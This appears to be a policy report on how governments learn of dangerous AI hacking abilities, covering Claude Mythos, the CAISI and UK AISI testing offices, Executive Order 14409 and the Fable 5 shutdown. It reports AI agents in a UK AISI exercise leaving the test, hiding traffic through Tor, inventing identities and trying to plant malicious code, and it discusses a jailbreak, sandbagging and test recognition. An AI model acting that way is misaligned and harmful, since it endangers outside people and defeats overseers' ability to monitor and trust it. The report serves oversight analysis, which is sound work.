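Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws that Claude Mythos found in Firefox as high severity. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* had earlier suggested that many were minor because the official notice credited only three to Claude, but Mozilla later explained that it groups flaws found by its own staff under a few entries. A high rating does not mean that an attacker could use the flaw, since Mozilla seldom builds exploits to check and an attack on Firefox usually requires several flaws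 together. In Mozilla's logs, the model also repeatedly tried an escape route that engineers had closed by redesigning part of the browser.

Good defences also stopped the model elsewhere. It found remotely triggerable flaws in Linux but could not exploit them. In outside tests, it failed to complete an attack on simulated industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported UK AISI's finding that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

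### The sceptics

Many commentators who doubted Anthropic's account relied on an experiment by AISLE, a security company with a competing system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort described giving eight smaller models a piece of code from the FreeBSD operating system containing a 17-year-old flaw that Anthropic had publicised. All eight found it. The cheapest cost 11 cents per million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Another small model worked out most of the OpenBSD flaw. Fort concluded that the advantage lies more in the system built around a model, which chooses where to look and checks the results, than in the model itself.

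Fort's experiment skipped much of the work of finding the flaw. Mythos Preview had scanned hundreds of FreeBSD files, while Fort gave his models the right function and an explanation of where its data came from. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models also received hints about what kind of flaw to look for. When Fort later gave six models the repaired code, only one consistently recognised it as safe. A tool that raises so many false alarms would overwhelm the people checking them. Fort acknowledged that he had not shown that small models could find and exploit the flaw unaided.

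Stronger evidence for the sceptics came in August. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes a researcher's automated workflow that reproduced Anthropic's findings with Opus 4.6, the smaller Sonnet 4.6 and the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.1. The workflow also found new flaws in widely used software. Reproducing a published discovery is easier than making it, but the new flaws show that a skilled user could get much of Mythos Preview's bug-finding ability from publicly available models.

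The sceptics' evidence is weaker on exploits, which were a main reason for restricting the model. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. The models Fort tested could discuss how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none thought of splitting an oversized attack across several messages, which was how Mythos Preview overcame the main obstacle. Several proposed other solutions, which Fort did not test.

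### Whether the gain had been forecast

Developers had already said publicly that their models were becoming more capable in cybersecurity. Nolan notes that in February, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high capability" in cybersecurity, and Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6's skill at finding flaws could help attackers as well as defenders. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Officials had good reason to expect a model that could write exploits, but it was harder to predict when one would arrive.

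Anthropic's earlier trend would have predicted a model as capable as Mythos Preview at a later date. The company tracks progress with its version of Epoch's index, and found that its models improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before. The range is wide because the result depends on which start date is chosen for the faster period, and because few tests were hard enough to measure the new model well. The index measures general ability, not just hacking.

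Anthropic attributed the acceleration to specific research advances that its staff made without much help from AI. It kept the details secret, so outsiders could not have accounted for these advances in a forecast. Searching for hacking-specific training would not have helped either. Carlini and colleagues write that nobody explicitly trained the model to exploit software, and that the ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently.

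What an official saw would also have depended on the test. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws from a description, the score rose from 67% for Opus 4.6 to 83% for Mythos Preview, which looks like steady progress. The number of Firefox exploits rose from 2 to 181. The 32-step network attack shows why two such results can differ so much. Partial results gave some warning, since Opus 4.6 had already caused roughly 250 lesser crashes in the open-source projects. An analyst who saw them could have guessed that full control was coming, but probably not that the next model would achieve it.

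### Why Anthropic warned a government it was suing

The dispute with the Pentagon began over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to remove its software from their work for the armed forces. President Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. By mid-April Anthropic was suing the Defense Department, and Trump's order was on hold during the court case.

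Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explained the briefings by saying "The government has to know about this stuff", and he promised to brief officials on future models too, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). Logan Graham, who led the company's security testing, expected other developers to release comparable models in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). If Graham was right, Anthropic could not have prevented the danger by keeping quiet, and earlier notice would let defenders repair more.

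Some officials saw a political manoeuvre. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quoted one who accused the company of "fear tactics" and said it was successfully using Mythos to "find friendly ears in the government". In mid-April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *Scoop* called the meeting a sign of a possible thaw and quoted a Trump adviser who said complaints about the dispute had pushed the matter up to Wiles.

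The warning also advertised the product. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations would use the model to find and repair flaws. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic may have lost few sales by restricting the model. It wrote in its leaked draft that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release, and Graham said the company had never formally planned to offer this version to everyone.

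In the earlier formula for the choice to report, the penalty for silence and the cost of delay were both close to zero. Reporting could also bring customers and allies, a benefit the formula leaves out. Public-spirited and commercial motives both favored reporting, so the case cannot show which mattered more. Officials should not expect the same openness from a developer whose report would delay a profitable launch.

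### How the dispute affected the response

The dispute did not stop Anthropic from warning the government, but it made the warning harder to act on. On 7 April an Anthropic official said the company had briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, but would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon. A week later Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the lawsuit had made the subject a "hot potato" for officials. Agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use the model, and the office said it was looking into the matter.

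The agencies with the most people to warn did not necessarily get access to the model. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the NSA was using Mythos Preview by 21 April, although it belongs to the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a risk. CAISI was reportedly testing the model, and the Treasury was negotiating for access. CISA still had no access. It had lost more than a third of its staff, and the president had proposed cutting as much as $707 million from its budget. According to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, Britain's intelligence services had access through UK AISI.

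CISA's exclusion mattered because water, power and transport companies look to it for advice on which threats to deal with first. Few of the security firms that serve those companies appeared to be in Anthropic's programme. Banks, by contrast, reportedly heard directly from Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, who met their executives and encouraged them to use Mythos to look for flaws. At state level, Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin that California's emergency services office issued three weeks after the launch, took some of its information second-hand from a description by Palo Alto Networks, one of Anthropic's partners.

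In June, Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026) relayed an Associated Press report that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems during a testing exercise, and that Anthropic had been working with the intelligence agencies. Paganini's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (2026) cited Senate testimony for the stronger claim in its title. The first account is safer to rely on, since a model can find a flaw without breaking in. Either way, the agencies learned of weaknesses in their own networks through a company that their parent department had blacklisted. By the time these reports appeared, the government had also restricted two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

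### How much time the restricted launch bought

Anthropic had a short lead over its closest rival, OpenAI, which was already finishing a similar model on the day Mythos Preview launched. UK AISI later found that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to *Firefox zero day Mozilla says Claude Mythos found 271 bugs*. By 1 May, CAISI was using GPT-5.5 as a benchmark for other models.

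An open-weight model would end the lead more completely than a rival's closed model. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, which implies that one would match Mythos Preview between August and November. Kimi K3 is consistent with this estimate, since it still trailed the leading American models in July.

| Possible end of the lead | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April launch | Days after 29 March report of briefings |
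|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI publishes a comparison using GPT-5.5 | 1 May | 24 | 33 |
| Open-weight models catch up in four months | 7 August | 122 | 131 |
| Graham's earliest date for a rival | 7 October | 183 | 192 |
| Open-weight models catch up in seven months | 7 November | 214 | 223 |

If repairs took 150 days, as in the opening example, a government that started on 29 March would have finished on 26 August, either 19 days too late or 73 days early. If Anthropic had instead sold the model to everyone on 7 April without effective safeguards, the government would have had nine days' warning. Compared with that, the restricted launch added four to seven months. The real gain was probably smaller, because Anthropic had no plan for such a sale and would presumably have taken some time to add safeguards.

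SingerLewak's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026) mentions reports that someone used the model without permission through an outside supplier, despite the restrictions on access. As of 29 April, Anthropic had not disclosed how this happened or whether the person had obtained anything beyond access.

The months helped some defenders more than others. Mozilla could repair hundreds of flaws in weeks because it had already built an automated system for finding and sorting them, which it used with Opus 4.6 before switching to the stronger model. Even so, more than 100 people contributed code. Other projects had longer to wait or more to do. Anthropic's rules allow up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to the software's maker and publishing the details, so a flaw reported on launch day could remain secret until 20 August.

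A fix also helps attackers, because comparing the old and new code shows them where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Anyone who delays an update is therefore in more danger once the fix is public. This is hardest on operators of industrial equipment. A security strategist told Axios that fixing a device on a cargo ship or a mobile phone mast is harder than running a software update.

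## Government testing of unreleased models

Anthropic decided when to brief officials about Mythos Preview and what to tell them. A government depends less on the developer's account if it can test an unreleased model itself. The United States and Britain have offices that do this, CAISI and UK AISI, but developers in both countries take part voluntarily.

### What the American agreements provide

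OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024 with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The companies promised it access to new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and renegotiated both agreements. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

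Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers learn little about whether a model could write an attack if it refuses to try. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and CAISI can work in classified environments. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not yet released.

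Testing a model before release can still mean testing it weeks after the developer's staff began using it. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before its launch. If a developer with the same timetable gave CAISI a model two weeks before releasing it to the public, the disclosure lag would be 28 days and the warning time 14. NIST's announcement mentions no duty to hand over a model when training ends, when its test scores jump or when staff start using it. It also mentions no minimum testing period and no power to delay a release.

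CAISI has to persuade people to act on its findings. Nobody in the federal government or at the frontier developers is legally required to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

### CAISI's difficulties in 2026

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a government technology fund raised the total to about $15 million. Transformer reported that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

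The American office, CAISI, has respected experts, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the government struggles to recruit people who could earn far more in industry. A House committee has approved a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the office will eventually need about $100 million.

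In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director of CAISI four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, Axios reported. The head of NIST has run the office since.

In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the NSA and other agencies to build a classified process for testing models. Officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also had it take down the announcement of its May agreements. In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the office publish where possible, arguing that its findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

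CAISI published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the halt was either incomplete or temporary at first. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the office had stopped publishing its research.

Dean Ball, a former White House staff member, made a more serious claim in June. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that CAISI staff had "reportedly" been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Mythos, and could not even talk to other agencies, but he named no source. The Hindustan Times article, which first appeared in the Wall Street Journal, said CAISI was still evaluating models and coordinating with agencies. Two people familiar with CAISI's work also told Transformer that it was still testing models. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, 24 days after the Mythos launch. This evidence is consistent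 with a brief or partial order, but not with a complete halt lasting months.

Officials can still read an unpublished assessment, so secrecy need not weaken early warning. But it does keep the findings from hospitals, power companies and outside researchers who might spot a mistake. It matters more whether the findings reach the people making decisions. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's restricted model days before the government forced the model offline in June, but CAISI's work had little influence on the decision.

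In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the office's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others expect the office to gain prominence and perhaps money. Testers who work close to decision-makers can warn them faster but also face more pressure to soften the warning.

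### Britain's access and the American request

UK AISI, which the British government founded in 2023, has no regulatory powers either. It relies on its relationships with developers, which have given it considerable access. In late 2024 it joined its American counterpart in testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. It has also attacked the systems that developers use internally to monitor their models, according to its published summaries of its work.

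UK AISI continued to publish through 2026. In May it reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, that the pace had increased, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none by CAISI. This suggests that UK AISI contributed more, though CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies could not list or chose not to.

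That access depended on the US government. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organization outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

On 24 September, Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems first and had followed this policy with every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed to Bloomberg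 that the request was made.

The policy does not necessarily shut Britain out. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, which would be consistent with an American review that finished early. But the longer American agencies test a model, the less time Britain has with it before launch. If a developer gives governments a model 30 days before launch and US agencies take 20 days, Britain has ten. If they take all 30, Britain gets the model when customers do. The United States loses something too, because Britain's larger and more experienced team looks at the model later or not at all. The best argument for the request is that a dangerous model could be stolen from any organization that has access to it, so each additional one adds risk.

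The administration reversed the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked how long this would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain has the better-funded testing office but can lose access to American models at the White House's request.

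### What a test can miss

Testers with full access to a model can still miss a dangerous ability, often because of weak elicitation. Evaluations usually cap the computing that a model may use on a task, and UK AISI found that raising the cap changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. An attacker who uses more computing may therefore get more out of a model than the testers did. Scores can also be too high, because a model that reaches the answer by cheating may lack the skill that the task was meant to measure. The institute found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

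Chance is another problem when a model succeeds only occasionally. If it succeeds in a fraction p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no success in n attempts is:

P(no success) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, testers who make 50 attempts have about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no successes. With 300 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%.

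| True success rate | Chance of no success in 50 attempts | Chance of no success in 300 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | Under 0.1% | 59 |
| 1% | 61% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 74% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no successes in n attempts can be fairly confident only that the true success rate is below 3/n, so fifty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of almost 6%.

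Such rare successes matter because an attacker can automate the attempts and needs only one to work. At a rate of 1%, a thousand attempts would produce about ten successes. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts, which suggests a similarly low rate. If its true rate was 0.5%, a tester who stopped after 50 attempts would have had a 78% chance of seeing no exploits.

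More attempts do not help when every attempt has the same fault. For example, a badly worded instruction can make a capable model fail 300 times. Also, 300 attempts at one puzzle are weak evidence of how the model will do on another.

Repeating a test also helps little if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers call a model's deliberate underperformance sandbagging. In April 2026 UK AISI reported on an AI agent it had placed in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. The experiment shows that an agent can work out who is testing it, a precondition for sandbagging, but not that this agent held anything back.

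Models' ability to recognize tests is most damaging to tests of how they choose to behave. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that these tests try to establish whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, rather than whether it can. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models, including a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released, would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed sabotage. This result is reassuring only to the extent that the models could not tell the test from real work, because a model that can tell the difference could pass by behaving well only when tested.

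Testers may also fail to look for an ability. They found Mythos Preview's unplanned skill at writing exploits because they already had hacking tests. An equally dangerous skill in a field without tests would have produced no score, and officials could have mistaken the missing score for a sign of safety. Open-ended tasks reduce this risk if someone reads the records of what the model did as well as checking whether it succeeded.

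### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having AI agents attack them. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To see the agents' full ability, staff gave them internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. In ten runs, an agent left the exercise and acted against real people or organizations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

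The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The British government therefore had direct evidence of the behaviour within three days, without waiting for a developer to report it. The institute told GitHub, the platform where the agent had been active, and began investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI.

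The institute detected the attack partly by luck. The alert came from its general security monitoring, which was not designed to watch the agents. If Mythos 5 had not used Tor, staff might have discovered the attack much later. The institute began auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

The number of runs also mattered. Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and accounted for nine of the ten in question. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took part in 35 and accounted for the other. At those rates, a set of ten runs would have included no such run about 10% of the time for Mythos 5 and 75% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are rough because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

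The incident is good evidence that these models could carry on a deceptive attack for days, but poor evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use. Mistakes in some of the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. The institute could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real. However, agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

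On 28 September, two months after the alarm, UK AISI published a simulated test of the same kind of attack and reported that GPT-6 Astra engaged in it more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute also restricted agents' internet access and began building systems to monitor them in real time. With fewer tools, however, an agent may appear less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands.

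### Assessors inside the companies

Government testers who receive a finished model would miss dangerous events during its development. According to FedScoop, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. Someone working inside a developer could learn of such an event as it happened and follow a model from its first internal use.

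Since late 2026, outside assessors have worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. This arrangement can provide evidence from unreleased models, which METR used in its published estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic.

Early warning requires more than permission to publish. An assessor who published details of a new hacking ability would inform attackers and defenders at the same time. If the assessor left the details out, officials might not know what to fix. A confidential report to a government avoids both problems, but a nonprofit assessor such as METR may need the company's consent to make one if it is bound by the company's confidentiality terms. An agreement could settle this beforehand by listing the dangers an assessor may report directly to a named official.

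Such a clause would also change the company's decision. In the earlier example, the developer would lose 50 by reporting, while staying silent carried a 30% chance of a penalty of 100. Suppose an assessor adds an independent 30% chance that officials find out. The combined chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, so the expected loss from silence rises to 51, slightly more than the loss from reporting. The developer might respond by showing assessors less, since it decides whether to let them in. Governments can reduce that risk by requiring access by law, or by asking assessors to state publicly whenever a company has refused them something.

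## Executive Order 14409 and the Fable 5 shutdown

Government testers and outside assessors study unreleased American models only with the developers' consent. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, kept this testing voluntary. Ten days later his Commerce Department used export controls, a much older power, to force two Anthropic models off the market. Since then developers have not known whether telling officials about a dangerous capability makes such an order less likely or more likely.

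### The text of the order

The testing provisions in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) cover only hacking. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but was no better at hacking than its predecessors, would fall outside the order.

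The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days", and help choose the trusted partners who get it early. A developer could therefore offer one day of access and still comply. An earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

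Under the order, the 30 days run up to the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". That can be weeks before public release, which news reports usually give as the end of the period. Some customers were testing Mythos Preview by 26 March, 12 days before its launch. Thirty days before that was 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using the model widely. If the order had existed then and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, officials would have had the model as early as Anthropic's ordinary employees did.

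The testing provisions end with a disclaimer that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. The disclaimer limits only the powers that the section itself creates, so it does not affect the authority over exports that Congress had already given the Commerce Department.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against hacking. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times beforehand and heard no objection. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers including the US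 government and UK AISI had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the government found out almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

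Accounts of 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

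The company sent technical staff to Washington, but the talks reached an impasse within days. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days offline. According to an Atlantic Council analysis, Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

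### The government's case and the objections to it

Officials did not publicly identify a specific threat, so their case is known mostly from anonymous remarks. One official told Axios that no other company's model passed the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration so that it could make sure its national security systems were hardened enough. This aim is sound in terms of warning time, because holding back a model gives defenders longer to make repairs. Another source accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said it could have avoided the shutdown by fixing the jailbreak or pausing access. Officials were also reportedly worried about unauthorized Chinese access (Fortune, 2026).

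Distrust had been growing before Jassy's call. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organizations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's finding may therefore have triggered the order without being its main cause.

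Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed no unusual capability. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also reports that every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set a transparent process for doing so.

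Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, gathered nearly 150 signatures for an open letter urging the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). He argued in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and have it find every flaw, and that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and said the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders would ask.

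These objections are strong against the claim that Amazon's finding was dangerous in itself, but weaker against the broader worry about safeguards. Anthropic ran the comparison tests itself, and it accepts that someone will probably one day find a universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities). An official who heard of a bypass two days after launch could reasonably wonder how soon that would happen. This worry does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given fewer safeguards and shared only with trusted partners. The quarrel over foreign partners explains that part of the order better.

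CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the order. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers examined the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The legal basis was also doubtful. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick to confirm that he had sent an "is informed" letter, a notice that a specific company needs an export licence. They cited a regulation on military intelligence uses, and asked what facts supported a finding of such use and whether unrestricted models had the same ability. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

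To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also more often blocks harmless requests from people using the model to write and repair software.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had begun discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with officials before Anthropic shut off Fable 5, and had let the White House preview the new model's abilities. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give the model only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The request was less voluntary in an account relayed by Tom's Hardware, in which Lutnick phoned Sam Altman,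 OpenAI's chief executive, and warned him not to release the model without approval.

The limited preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's executives could not explain how officials chose the customers. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported that the executives sent the government a list and got feedback on it. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

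Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quoted Altman calling the government's technical capabilities "impressive" and saying that OpenAI had made "many changes" after the discussions. However, OpenAI had written when it announced the preview that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

The release went fairly well as early warning. Officials knew the model was coming at least 27 days before the public could use it. The thirteen extra days gave CAISI time to test the model and OpenAI time to change it while few customers had access, though they would have covered only a small part of the 150 days of repairs in the opening example.

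The criterion for intervening was less satisfactory. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. But GPT-5.5 had already roughly matched Mythos Preview in UK AISI's tests, and the government had not intervened when OpenAI sold it to the public. OpenAI could not have known from this precedent which of its models would need approval.

### The secret framework

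Officials finished the framework required by the June order at the start of August and presented it to selected companies at the White House on 4 August. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, Axios reported, so public knowledge of it depends on what attendees remember. The threshold for coverage is classified, but the rest of the framework need not be classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified was not a reason to broadcast it to everyone. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November.

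Attendees said the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. One source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, expected the framework to bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in practice, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. CBS News (2026) reported that OpenAI later submitted its Astra model for review.

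Two details reported by Axios could make warnings later. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, and companies would have to limit their own employees' access during the review. Submitting a late version lets testers see the safeguards customers will get. But suppose a developer normally uses a model in-house for 42 days before launch, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If it submits the model 30 days before launch, the government learns of it on day 12 of in-house use, and staff work under restrictions for 30 days. If it submits the model five days before launch, the government learns of it on day 37, and the restrictions last only five days. A company that wants its engineers to use the new model therefore has good reason to submit it later.

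The framework exempts open-weight models, whether American or Chinese. The exemption changes little for Chinese models, because their makers had no reason to volunteer. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," an adviser at a lobbying firm said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The exemption for American models is harder to defend, because their release is irreversible. It does little harm as long as the best open models trail the closed ones, because officials will usually have seen a dangerous ability in a closed model first. But if an American company published the weights of a leading model without telling anyone beforehand, the government would have no warning.

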